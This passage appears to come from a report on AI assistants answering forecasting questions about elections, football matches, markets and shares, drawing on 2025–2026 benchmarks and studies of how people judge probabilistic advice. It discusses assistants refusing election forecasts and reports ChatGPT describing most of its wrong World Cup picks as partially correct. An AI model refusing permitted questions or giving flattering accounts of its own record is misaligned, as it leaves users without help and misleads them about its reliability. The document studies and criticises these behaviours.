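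The forced answers also show why a bare pick is worth little. In Opper's test, at least five models stated or assumed that a Democrat was president, although Trump was in office. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, so these models applied a sensible rule to the wrong party. When Wheeler had the chatbots answer without the polls, six said that Republicans would keep the Senate. As with the World Cup picks, the ten chatbots' agreement means little because they were reading the same few websites.

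### Neutrality and errors

A company whose assistant tells millions of people that one party will win can expect accusations of bias, even though a forecast is not an endorsement. Refusing every such question can still affect candidates or voters unequally in practice, although it seems the safest way to stay neutral. Claude 3 Haiku refused for one candidate and not the other, and Copilot refused far more often in English than in German.

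Assistants also do things that are politically riskier than forecasting. Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups* reports daily tests of the models behind the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The prompts describe an undecided voter's priority, such as limiting oil drilling in Alaska, and ask which candidate fits it best. The models name candidates, and when asked identical questions, at least one of the four disagreed with the others 42% of the time. Naming a candidate is much closer to telling someone how to vote than reporting who leads the polls is. Voting Monitor's *Michigan Senate Race 2026* says that its measure is not a forecast, so these picks shouldn't count as election predictions.

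The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a case in which advice depended on a forecast. A Democratic voter in Los Angeles wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the top two in the mayoral primary, and Claude recommended voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate, Nithya Raman. Such tactical advice makes sense only with some view of where the candidates are likely to finish. An assistant that gives it but refuses to discuss the candidates' chances hides the part of its reasoning that the voter most needs to check.

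Sandle (2026) argues in *Can chatbots predict election results?* that chatbots' power to shape elections may be a greater concern than whether they can predict them. That is a good reason for caution about voting recommendations, but it applies to forecasts mainly if they change how people vote or whether they vote.

The case for refusing is stronger when it comes to errors. A pundit's mistake reaches that pundit's audience, but a fault in a popular assistant can reach everyone who asks a similar question. Several tests from 2026 found plenty of faults:

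- de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, checked six models' answers about voting rules in ten states. They judged that 12% of the English answers could seriously mislead a voter, because they were inaccurate or out of date. For Spanish answers the figure was 18%.
- Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a study by the company Forum AI, in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error.
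- Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, analysed more than 3,000 guides from six chatbots. ChatGPT invented a Senate race in Missouri, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office.

The first two percentages differ partly because the tests covered different questions and counted different things as errors. The ten states in the first test were also ones where rules had recently changed or were in dispute, which probably made mistakes more likely.

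Most of these errors concern facts, so they give only limited support for a ban on forecasts. Someone given the wrong registration deadline can lose their chance to vote. "Polls give Jones a small lead" can be wrong too, but the harm is less direct, and a reader can check the poll. If the error rate were a good reason to decline questions, assistants should decline those about voting procedures first. Stanusch and colleagues favour strict blocking of election topics unless companies can show that other safeguards work. But they worried mainly about false information and propaganda made with chatbots, and a ban on forecasts alone would do little about either.

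Refusing also makes users look elsewhere or rely on a guess. It doesn't keep the information out of public view, because newspapers, forecasting sites and prediction markets publish their estimates. This hardly matters to someone who is idly curious, but a volunteer deciding which district to canvass, or a voter choosing between two similar candidates to stop a third from winning, needs to know the chances.

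### Do forecasts keep people from voting?

People who believe the result is settled may not bother to vote. The best-known evidence comes from *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020), which includes two experiments and an analysis of survey data from the 2016 presidential election.

In the first experiment, people read about a hypothetical race and saw a forecast of the leading candidate's vote share, chance of winning, or both. Seeing the chance of winning made people more certain that the leader would win. Some also confused the two numbers, for instance giving the vote share when asked for the chance of winning.

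In the second experiment, a voting game with real money, participants paid a small sum to vote and ended up with more money if their side won. They voted less often when shown that one side had a very high chance of winning. Forecasts of the vote share had no clear effect on turnout. In the 2016 survey data, people who expected a decisive result were less likely to report having voted.

The first experiment is a good reason for assistants to explain what a percentage means. The evidence on turnout is weaker. A game that charges people to vote leaves out habit, a sense of duty and the other contests on the ballot. The survey result could have a different cause, since people who care less about politics may be both less likely to vote and less careful in judging how close a race is.

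Field experiments in real elections, however, have found little effect on turnout. Before the 2010 elections for US state governors, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues showed some voters polls suggesting a close race and others polls suggesting a clear lead (*One in a Million*, 2020). The polls changed what people believed about the race but not whether they voted. A larger follow-up in 2014 also found little effect. These experiments don't settle the question, because they used polls, while Westwood and colleagues found their effect with win probabilities.

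If a candidate leads by 52% to 48% and a forecast keeps only the leader's supporters at home, about 8% of them would have to stay home to erase the lead (4 ÷ 52). In a race at 50.5% to 49.5%, about 2% would be enough. But a forecast for a race that close should put the leader's chance of winning near 50%, which gives supporters little reason to think their votes aren't needed.

An assistant that repeats a published forecast adds to the forecast's effect on turnout only among people who would not otherwise have seen it. On this evidence, the risk to turnout is a reason to avoid presenting a likely win as certain and to mention that the other candidate can still win, but it is not enough to justify refusing to predict.

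### Quoting a poll, a forecast or a market

An assistant can report what someone else has published instead of making its own prediction or refusing to answer. Suppose Rivera and Holt are the only candidates for a Senate seat, and a user asks in late October who will win.

| Source | Possible answer | What the number describes |
|---|---|---|
| Poll | "In a poll taken on 14–17 October, 52% backed Rivera and 48% Holt." | How people said they would vote on those dates |
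| Named forecast | "On 20 October, the university's forecast gave Rivera a 70% chance." | The chance of winning, according to one model |
| Market price | "On 20 October, a contract on Rivera cost 70 cents on Kalshi." | The chance of winning that traders' bets imply |

The poll is the easiest to explain and the least tied to anyone's opinion about the result, but the user still has to judge how safe a four-point lead is. A named forecast estimates the chance of winning by combining polls with other evidence, and its quality depends on the model. A market price also gives an estimate and can change within minutes of new information, but citing it brings up betting.

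All three need a date, because without one a user can't tell whether the number came before or after a debate or a scandal. They also need a named source, so that the user can check the number and the assistant doesn't seem to be picking a side. A company should fix its order of preference for sources in advance and use it for every race, rather than choose whichever source makes a favoured candidate look strongest.

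On 1 November 2026, Voting Monitor listed three figures for Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, the Democrat running for governor of Alaska: chatbots picked him in about 49% of their answers, polls had him at 48% of the vote, and betting markets gave him an 87.5% chance of winning. The first figure describes how often he matched a voter's priorities, so it is neither a vote share nor a chance of winning. A reader could easily mistake the 48% for his chance of winning and think the race was about even, when traders considered him a strong favourite.

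The same page also gives conflicting poll results. Its summary puts the Republican Bernadette Wilson about 20 points behind Kreiss-Tomkins, but a chart further down has her ahead by 2.4 points. An assistant that quoted "the polls" from this page could have reported either figure. Naming the pollster and the dates would at least let a user check which one was right.

### A 70% chance of winning and a 52% share of the vote

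In the race between Rivera and Holt, a forecast that Rivera will get 52% of the vote and a forecast that Rivera has a 70% chance of winning can both be correct. Past elections show that vote share estimates are often off by several points. If the possible results follow a bell curve centred on 52% with a standard deviation of 3.8 points, about two-thirds of them lie between 48.2% and 55.8%. Rivera wins with anything above 50%, which is 2 points, or 0.53 standard deviations, below the centre. About 70% of the possible results are above 50%.

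The same expected vote share can go with very different chances of winning, depending on how uncertain the estimate is.

| Expected share for Rivera | Standard deviation | Rivera's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 1 point | 98% |
| 52% | 2 points | 84% |
| 52% | 3.8 points | 70% |
| 52% | 8 points | 60% |

Someone who mistakes the 70% for a vote share will expect Rivera to win by 40 points, which is practically impossible under this forecast, while someone who takes the 52% as a chance of winning will think the race is almost even. If Holt wins with 51%, the vote-share forecast was off by only 3 points, even though the favourite lost.

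A short answer can distinguish the chance of winning from the expected vote share: "Rivera is the favourite, with about a 70% chance of winning according to the university's 20 October forecast. The projected vote is close, around 52% to 48%, and Holt would win about 3 out of 10 races like this one."

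## Where the probability should come from

The answer about Rivera quoted a university's forecast. The assistant could also have quoted a market price or estimated the probability itself. The three often differ by a few points, and the best reason to prefer one is that it has been more accurate. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 compare language models with markets and, less often, with skilled human forecasters.

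### Four assistants against the betting odds

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), Ding, Guo and Xu describe WC2026-Agents, the test that comes closest to the products people use. About a day before each of the 104 World Cup matches, they gave the same prompt to four assistants through their consumer interfaces, with web search on. Each assistant had to give the chances of a draw and of a win for either team, and could stake up to $100 of imaginary money. Before Norway beat Brazil 2–1, for instance, one assistant gave Brazil a 55% chance of winning, Norway 20% and a draw 25%, and staked $40 on Brazil.

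| Forecaster | Brier score (0 to 2, lower is better) | Top pick was right | Betting return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 66% | −18% |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 0.471 | 68% | +10% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 0.473 | 68% | +8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.483 | 65% | +4% |
| Betting odds | 0.469 | 68% | +10% for $100 on every favourite |

The betting odds scored better than all four assistants, but their lead over Claude and Grok was less than 0.002, which is too small to be meaningful over 104 matches. An assistant that searches the web is therefore about as accurate as the betting market on World Cup football.

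The assistants did about as well as the market largely because their forecasts were nearly the same as the market's. Each assistant's probabilities for the first-named team had a correlation of at least 0.97 with those from the odds. All four assistants agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches, and ChatGPT and Grok agreed in every match. In each of the other eight matches, one assistant disagreed with the other three, and the odds were close to even.

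The assistants' bets differed much more than their forecasts. Claude mentioned the odds every time, yet it placed 58% of its bets against the market's favourite and lost 18% of what it staked. Grok bet against the favourite only five times and gained 10%, the same return as betting $100 on every favourite. Favourites did unusually well in this tournament, so the returns mostly reflect how often each assistant backed them and are weak evidence of forecasting skill.

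After each match, the researchers gave the assistants the final score and asked them to judge their own forecasts. ChatGPT described only 36% of its wrong picks as incorrect and most of the others as partially correct. Gemini described 86% of its wrong picks as incorrect. An assistant's own account of how its predictions turned out therefore can't replace a written record.

The prompt included instructions not to refuse, to search the web and to give probabilities. The test therefore shows only what the assistants can do with those instructions. Someone who just types "Who wins tonight?" might get a bare name and no search.

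### What a web search adds

LLM-SoccerArena, the World Cup test by Schröder and colleagues, covered the same matches under more controlled conditions. Seven models forecast each of the 104 matches at three times before it began, with and without web search and with two versions of the prompt, for a total of 8,736 forecasts. The researchers used developer interfaces, not the consumer apps.

For forecasts made a day before kick-off, web search improved the average Brier score from 0.535 to 0.512. The size of this 0.023 gain is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.040), but it was statistically significant, unlike the differences between the models.

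The models also did well without searching. Giving each outcome a probability of one third scores 0.667, so about 85% of the models' improvement on that score came from their training rather than from search. But World Cup teams are among the most written-about in sport, and a model's training data would presumably include much less about Rovers and Albion if they played in a minor league.

Assistants that can search don't always do it. With search switched on, the models used it for 84.5% of forecasts, and one used it for only 48.4%. Search added about 11 cents and four seconds per forecast, which gives companies some reason to skip it for casual questions. Repeating the forecast two hours before kick-off improved the score by only another 0.002.

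One version of the prompt asked for the most likely scoreline first, and the other asked for the probabilities first. The order made no difference to accuracy, with average scores within 0.001 of each other. But the scoreline and the probabilities often pointed to different results, including in about 20% of forecasts when models searched and gave probabilities first. Both can be right, because 1–1 can be the most likely single score even when 1–0, 2–0, 2–1 and the other home wins together are more likely than a draw. An assistant should therefore base its pick on the probabilities, or it may predict a draw when a home win is more likely.

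Asking for a story may do more harm. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) had models write a scene in which two famous forecasters discuss the event on the day of the result. The Brier score of OpenAI's o3 worsened from 0.135 to 0.199 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most other models did worse too. These models are now old, but a user who jokingly asks for "tomorrow's match report" is making a similar request.

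The models' stated confidence helped separate easy matches from hard ones, but the models used the scale differently, so Schröder and colleagues had to rank it separately for each model and type of prompt. A company with thousands of logged answers could do the same, but a user who sees a single "confidence: 0.8" has nothing to compare it with.

Gemini, forecasting two hours before kick-off with search on, matched the closing odds' score of 0.498. The other six models scored between 0.500 and 0.529, and none of the seven was reliably better than the odds.

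These scores are not comparable with those from WC2026-Agents, where the odds scored 0.469 on the same 104 matches. Ding and colleagues used opening odds, mostly from one bookmaker, while Schröder and colleagues used the last odds before kick-off from a median of 24 bookmakers. The choice of odds probably explains only part of the gap, because later odds should be at least as accurate as early ones, and the models also scored better in the first test. The outcome favoured by the market was correct in 71 matches by one count and 66 by the other, so the researchers may have recorded some results differently, perhaps those of knockout matches decided in extra time. It is safer to compare each model only with the odds in its own test.

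### Politics, economics and other events

The World Cup evidence suggests that an assistant is about as accurate when it searches and makes its own estimate as when it quotes the odds. The market price helps much more with one-off events in politics or economics.

The most recent evidence comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing forecasting test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the other half are about data series such as economic statistics and share prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed the market questions using results up to 11 August 2026. Of 527 entries, 442 scored reliably worse than the market price on the day the forecasts were due. None scored reliably better once the analysis allowed for the few that would look good by luck among so many.

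Most forecasters had also seen a price, but it was ten days older. ForecastBench ran its own baseline models twice on the same questions, with and without that price, to find out how much it helped. ForecastBench reports scores as 100 × (1 − √Brier), where higher is better.

| Forecast | Index | Approximate Brier score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for every question | 50 | 0.25 |
| Models without the price | 51.5 | 0.24 |
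| Models with the price | 68.1 | 0.10 |
| The same price, copied unchanged | 70.9 | 0.085 |

Without the market price, the models did little better than answering 50% every time. With it, they did far better, but their adjustments made their forecasts slightly less accurate than the price itself. The models' figures are medians over 30 runs, so the newest models may do better, but the result is still a strong reason for an assistant not to adjust a market price on a hunch.

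The age of a price also matters. Where Dominus could compare the two, the price from the due date scored 0.077 and the price from ten days earlier scored 0.084, about 10% worse. Half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0 or 100%, so they were nearly settled. An old price could be further off for questions that are still open, which are the ones people tend to ask about.

The best AI systems do much better than these baseline models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions.

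Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the comparison because the human forecasts all date from a single round in 2024, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer. The blog Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated in July that the top professionals were still slightly ahead, with parity about six months away, but added that this might understate recent progress. The Forecasting Research Institute itself says its results fit parity better than an AI lead, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

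The gap between AI models and superforecasters has closed quickly. An earlier report, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, ranked GPT-4.5 as the best model, with a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). As recently as April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on the index.

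Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for each, filters the results and combines forecasts from several models. A chatbot answering a one-line question does nothing like this, so this progress doesn't show that its offhand estimate is now as good as a superforecaster's. After Dominus's correction, neither Cassi's system nor the superforecasters were reliably more accurate than the market, and an assistant can quote a market price in seconds.

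Prophet Arena, an older test, offers some evidence about when a model might improve on a market price. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 1,367 Kalshi events, about three-quarters of them in sport. The models saw news reports and current prices. GPT-5 had the best score among the models in the main results, 0.184, but that only tied with the market's 0.187, even though GPT-5 had seen the prices. In a smaller experiment with 100 events, models that saw only the prices did almost as well on average as those that also saw news.

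Several models scored better than the market well before an event, but the market was better in the last few hours, partly because trading can continue during a match. Yang and colleagues left forecasts from the final three hours out of their main comparison, which helped the models. The live price is the better choice when a user asks "Who wins tonight?" shortly before kick-off. A careful estimate by the assistant might be as good for "Who will win the league next year?", although no one seems to have tested this with current consumer assistants.

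Models that see only the question do much worse. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models on 3,000 Polymarket questions without giving them news, prices or search. On the later half of the questions, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, slightly better than the 0.216 from giving every question the same probability, equal to the overall share of "yes" results. Even this small gain may overstate the models' forecasting ability. The later questions start at the end of June 2025, and three of the four Claude models had training data from after that date, so they could have seen some of the results.

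The evidence on which subjects assistants can forecast without help is inconsistent. On Metaculus questions from 2024, Lu found that nearly all models did better on politics than on economics, perhaps because the economic questions often asked whether a figure would fall within a narrow range. In the Polymarket test, Claude Opus 4.1 did best on geopolitics, with a score of 0.102, while the newer Opus 4.6 did worst on the same 34 questions, with 0.229. With such a large difference between two models from the same company, there is little support for a rule such as "trust it on politics."

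### Overconfidence and underconfidence

If assistants' own estimates were always too high or too low by a similar amount, a company could correct them. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) appears to show severe overconfidence. In its test, KalshiBench, five models answered 300 Kalshi questions without web search. GPT-5.2 apparently gave some events a chance above 90%, but only 34% of those events happened.

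That figure is probably wrong. The prompt called for a yes-or-no answer, then the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a probability below 50% only once. It was probably giving the probability that its own answer was right, so "no, 95" meant a 95% chance of "no", but Nel scored it as a 95% chance of "yes". Three of the other four models show the same mismatch to a lesser degree.

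Some overconfidence remains after allowing for this. When GPT-5.2 gave a number above 90, its yes-or-no answer was wrong 28% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, whose numbers mostly matched its answers, gave 20 events an average chance of 95%, and 14 of them happened.

In WC2026-Agents, by contrast, all four assistants were underconfident. Their top picks won more often than their probabilities implied. ChatGPT gave its top picks an average chance of about 57%, and 68% of them won, a gap of 11 points.

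The assistants most likely looked underconfident because they stayed close to the betting odds, which were also too low for favourites. Favourites with a market-implied probability near 48% won 62% of the time, and those near 62% won 78%. A tournament with few upsets makes any cautious forecaster look underconfident. If each pick had a true 57% chance of winning, luck alone would often move the share of winners over 104 matches by 5 points and occasionally by 10. The four assistants made nearly the same picks, so their results aren't independent confirmations. Schröder and colleagues found no consistent bias in either direction on the same matches, and differences in how the two research teams recorded results could explain some of the disagreement.

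The tests also differed in ways that could affect confidence:

- The World Cup assistants could look up odds and team news. The KalshiBench models had to rely on what they remembered, which may have been out of date.
- The World Cup prompt asked for the chances of all three results, which makes a forecaster consider the alternatives. KalshiBench asked for an answer first and a number afterwards, which may encourage a model to defend its choice.
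- Nel suggests that long reasoning can strengthen a model's first guess, and that training may reward confident answers because people prefer them.

Prophet Arena's results fit the first explanation. Its models had access to news and market prices, and most of them gave lower probabilities than the market to outcomes that happened, especially when the market's probability was close to 100%. But no experiment has changed one of these factors at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

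No general correction is safe. Adding 10 percentage points to every favourite's probability would have improved the World Cup forecasts but made the KalshiBench forecasts worse. A company could fit a correction to its own assistant's past answers on one kind of question, but would have to recheck it whenever the model or the search tool changed.

### When several assistants agree

When a user gets "Spain" from ChatGPT and then from Gemini, the second answer adds very little evidence, though it may make the user feel surer. The matching picks that journalists collected also add very little.

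Schröder and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.94 between different models' probabilities. Before the tournament, they asked the seven models which team would win each group, with and without search, using both versions of the prompt. All 28 answers for Group K named Portugal, but Colombia won it. In WC2026-Agents, ChatGPT's top pick was wrong in 33 matches. The four assistants disagreed on only eight matches, so all four were wrong together in at least 25.

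Averaging forecasts helps only to the extent that they differ. Suppose one assistant gives Rovers a 55% chance of winning, another gives 59%, and the user takes the average, 57%. On the yes-or-no Brier scale from 0 to 1, the 57% forecast beats the average score of the other two by the square of half their difference, whatever the result. That is 0.02², or 0.0004. With forecasts of 37% and 77%, the gain would be 0.04, a hundred times as large. When Schröder and colleagues averaged the forecasts of all seven models, the score was only 0.0047 better than the average model's on the 0-to-2 scale.

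Ding and colleagues think the assistants agree because they read the same web pages, but that can't be the whole reason. In LLM-SoccerArena, the models' forecasts were about as similar without search as with it, probably because the models had learned much the same things about the teams in training. Gemini mentioned the odds in only 12% of its WC2026-Agents forecasts, yet its forecasts were still close to them. Telling a second assistant to ignore the odds therefore wouldn't make its forecast independent.

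A second assistant can still catch a blunder, such as an answer about the wrong match or last season's team. If two assistants differ by 20 percentage points on a major match, one of them has probably misread the question or failed to search. If they name different winners but give similar probabilities for each team, the match is probably close.

### Thin markets and published forecasts

Markets' good record in these tests comes mainly from events that many people trade. Yang and colleagues, for example, chose Kalshi events partly for their popularity. The results are therefore little evidence of how accurate a market with a handful of traders would be.

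Suppose a prediction market contract on a candidate winning a local election last traded three weeks ago, at 57 cents. The highest offer to buy is now 40 cents and the lowest offer to sell is 65 cents. The site may still display 57%, but no one is offering to trade at that price, and any probability between 40% and 65% would fit the offers. An assistant should treat this as a rough range at best, and reporting 57% as the market's estimate would be misleading.

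Bookmakers' odds can contain errors too. Ding and colleagues had to correct one set because the implied margin was impossible. An assistant can catch such errors by checking the margin, which averaged about 5 points in their data. A negative or very large margin suggests a typing error, a missing outcome or odds from different times. For major matches, taking the median of several bookmakers, as Schröder and colleagues did, protects against one bad source.

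A published forecast is a good alternative if the forecaster has a track record. On 57 ForecastBench market questions, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market 0.100 (lower is better), although a difference that size could be luck. In Lu's 2025 test, a group of experienced Metaculus forecasters did better than every model. Neither group covers every question a user might ask, but there are often published forecasts for elections and major economic announcements.

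A published forecast is often harder to date than a price. Schröder and colleagues considered adding forecasts from Opta and several statistical models to their comparison, but left them out because they couldn't reproduce the forecasts or confirm exactly when each was made. An assistant has the same problem with dates when it finds "Spain 16%" in an undated article. If it can't tell whether the forecast came before an important injury, it should keep looking or mention the doubt.

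### Share prices

An assistant asked "Will this share go up?" can't get a probability directly from the share price. A price of £50 reflects what buyers already expect of the company, but neither it nor an analyst's target of £60 gives the percentage chance that the price will be higher next month. The prices of options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share at a set price, give some indication of how far traders expect the share to move, but turning that into a probability takes a model and several assumptions. Prediction markets list some contracts on stock indexes and companies, but there may be none for the share and date the user has in mind.

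We can learn almost nothing from the tests about how well assistants would estimate the chance themselves. ForecastBench's data questions cover share prices, economic statistics, armed conflicts and Wikipedia data. By July 2026, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on these questions as a whole, but the ranking doesn't show how well they forecast share prices. Claude Opus 4.5 got six of KalshiBench's eight financial questions right, but answering "no" to all eight would have got seven right. In the Polymarket test, the four Claude models' finance scores ranged from 0.101 to 0.218, on at most 14 questions each.

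An assistant can at least look up how often the price has risen over similar periods. Suppose the share closed higher on 131 of the last 250 trading days, or 52%. Chance alone typically moves that figure by about 3 points, so 52% is indistinguishable from 50%. The assistant can fairly say that tomorrow is close to a coin toss and that it has found no good reason to lean either way. For a longer forecast, it should count how often the price rose over periods of that length, because a daily figure doesn't carry over to a year.

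### A procedure for finding the number

These results support the following order of work for an assistant that has decided to answer:

1. Search, even if the answer seems obvious. Check which event the user means and that it hasn't already happened.
2. Look for a current price for exactly that event, from a market with recent trades or from several bookmakers. A price for reaching the next round won't do for a question about the result after 90 minutes.
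3. Remove the bookmaker's margin, and keep the name of the source and the time of the price.
4. If important news has come out since then, look for a newer price before trying to adjust the old one.
5. If there is no usable price, use a dated forecast from someone with a track record.
6. If there is neither, start from how often similar things have happened, adjust for what the search turned up, and tell the user that the number is the assistant's own estimate.

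A company may not want its assistant to quote bookmakers or betting exchanges. Going straight to the fifth or sixth step would lose little accuracy for a major football match, since assistants that searched scored almost as well as the odds. It could lose a lot for a one-off political or economic event, so a good published forecast matters more there.

For Rovers against Albion, the assistant stops at the third step and answers, "About 57%, going by bookmakers' odds at noon today." For a Sunday match in a local amateur league, it will probably find no odds or forecast. If home teams in that league win 45% of their matches, and the home side is third in the table and its opponent ninth, the assistant might say, "Probably the home side, perhaps 55%. I couldn't find any odds, so that's my own rough estimate from the league table."

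## Giving a pick, a probability or both

An assistant that has estimated a probability must decide how much of the estimate to share. If it gives Rovers a 57% chance of winning tonight, a draw 25% and Albion 18%, it can say "Rovers", list the percentages, or say "Rovers, about 57%".

### What a bare pick costs

Someone who hears only "Rovers" has to guess how strong the favourite is, and how much accuracy they lose by not hearing the probability depends on that guess. The table gives the average Brier score, on a scale from 0 to 2, for four beliefs about the match.

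| Belief (Rovers/draw/Albion) | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 57/25/18, the assistant's own forecast | 0.58 |
| 75/15/10 | 0.63 |
| One third each, from someone who knows nothing | 0.67 |
| 100/0/0, from someone who treats the pick as certain | 0.86 |

Hardly anyone treats a football tip as certain, but a person who does scores 0 if Rovers win and has a 43% chance of scoring 2. Their average score is 0.86, which is worse than if they hadn't asked. A person who takes "Rovers" to mean about 75% is overconfident but still better informed than someone who knows nothing.

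### The case for picks

Someone who asks "Who wins tonight?" is asking for a name, and a pick gives them one. A pick also suits casual fun, because a friend can agree with it, laugh at it or bring it up the next morning, and someone filling in an office prediction game needs one team per match.

People with serious decisions to make often want a single answer too. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), by an economist who produces population projections for local councils, reports that planners usually look for one number per year. A range would be more honest, but the planners would then have to explain it to elected officials.

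Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe the choice as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They examined it in three studies that asked people to rank estimates by preference. A vague estimate is more likely to be right but tells the listener less. In tonight's match, the answer "Rovers" has a 57% chance of being right, "Rovers or a draw" has an 82% chance, and "Rovers, Albion or a draw" is certain to be right but useless.

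Dorst and Mandelkern apply the same idea to who will win the Republican nomination. "Trump or DeSantis" is more likely to be right than "Trump", but "Trump" is more informative. They argue that people who give the narrower answer aren't necessarily overconfident, because they may be making a guess specific enough to be useful. By this reasoning, answering "Rovers" doesn't have to be a claim of certainty.

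The conflict is worst for a speaker who knows little. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precise their answers would be, and those who knew little often gave answers more precise than their own confidence justified. They could avoid the conflict when "don't know" was an option. An assistant that hasn't searched for tonight's match must similarly choose between naming a team without support and refusing to answer. A probability eases the conflict, because "Rovers, about 57%" names one team and makes clear that such a pick will often be wrong.

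INFORMS's *People Care More About Being Right Than Avoiding Mistakes, New Study Finds* (2026) summarises 16 studies by Berkeley Dietvorst of the University of Chicago. Participants tended to choose predictions with the best chance of being exactly right over predictions with a smaller expected error. Their satisfaction dropped sharply when a prediction went from perfect to slightly wrong, but much less as the error grew further.

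They judge other forecasters in a similar way. In an experiment by Naborn and Bogard (2024), one pundit predicted that Smith would win an election by 9 points and another that Jones would win by 1. Smith won by 3, so the first pundit was off by 6 points and the second by 4. The 164 participants preferred the first pundit, who had named the winner. The preference was weaker in a second experiment about half-time leads in a basketball-style game, where being ahead mattered less.

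That preference makes sense if someone cares only about the winner, but it is not a good guide to who will pick the next one. When Naborn and Bogard ran a simulated tournament with professional forecasts of American football games, forecasters who had picked the last winner were about 4% less likely to pick the next one than those who had come closest to the margin of victory. Users will probably still judge an assistant by its picks, even if it also gives a percentage.

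### How people rate uncertain advice

A company might conclude from this that users want a confident pick and would find a percentage evasive. Gaertig and Simmons (2018) tested that idea in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, which reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. The predictions covered stocks, sports and weather, according to *Confident advisers valued over certain ones*, an article in the Australian legal magazine LSJ.

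In the first six studies, people recruited online predicted basketball or baseball games on the day they were played and earned more if they were right. For each game they received advice, supposedly from a different person each time. The advice was always good, because the researchers based it on betting markets. The researchers separately varied whether the adviser sounded confident and whether the advice itself allowed for doubt. Participants then rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives several of the wordings, including one that uses the same 57% figure as tonight's match.

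| Wording | Rating compared with "The Chicago Cubs will win this game" |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but I think …" | Lower |
| "… will probably win the game" | Lower |
| "I am 57% confident that …" | About the same |
| "There is a 57% chance that …" | Higher |
| "There is about a 57% chance that …" | Higher |

Participants disliked advisers who said they were unsure, but they did not dislike advice that contained a probability, a range ("between 197 and 217 points") or the phrase "more likely". They were also just as willing to follow this uncertain advice when they made their own predictions.

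"Probably" was the exception, which is awkward for assistants because it is a natural word for a casual answer. It may sound as if the speaker is covering themselves, whereas "57%" sounds as if somebody has worked something out. That would fit the poorer result for "I am 57% confident", which also draws attention to the speaker. But this explanation is at best incomplete, because people accepted "more likely", which contains no number.

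Two further studies had participants choose between two advisers. When one made a flat prediction and the other gave an approximate chance, 82.4% chose the adviser who gave a chance if that adviser came second, and 83.8% did if that adviser came first. The economist who advises councils found this puzzling because it seemed to imply that people prefer "95% certain" to "100% certain", and suggested that people may not find claims of complete certainty credible.

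These results cast some doubt on the default in OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, which is to give percentages only on request. Its suggested wordings, such as "I think" and "It might be", are closer to those that participants rated lower. But the participants were trying to win money with their predictions, so a percentage was useful to them. Someone making conversation about the match might well find 57% needlessly precise.

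### Whether people follow it

People can rate an adviser highly and still ignore the advice, so Gaertig and Simmons (2023) measured how people used the advice in 12 studies with 17,615 participants (*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*). A confidence interval is a range that should contain the true answer with a stated probability.

Participants first made their own prediction, such as the total points in an American football game. They then saw an adviser's best guess, for example 45 points. Some also read that the total had a 75% chance of falling between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own number or the adviser's, and earned a bonus if the submitted number was close.

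| Prediction | Adviser | Chose the adviser's number, no interval | With interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in American football games (largest study) | Statistical model | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| Hits in baseball games | Statistical model | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| Hits in baseball games, with random advice | Person | 31.1% | 35.4% |
| Preferences of 100 survey respondents | Person | 34.8% | About 41% |

The interval made advice more persuasive in 11 of the 12 studies in the table, and the effect was statistically significant in seven of those. It was usually small, at about 3 percentage points in the sports studies. In the first baseball study, the interval seemed to make advice less persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

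In the third row's study, the adviser's numbers were random, yet adding a range still made people more likely to use them. Another study compared good advice with random advice directly. People followed the good advice more often, but adding an interval increased their use of both by about the same amount. In the survey study, a 95% interval persuaded people no more than a 75% interval. Showing uncertainty seems to make a forecaster look competent regardless of the forecast's quality, so an assistant that invents a percentage could look more competent than it is.

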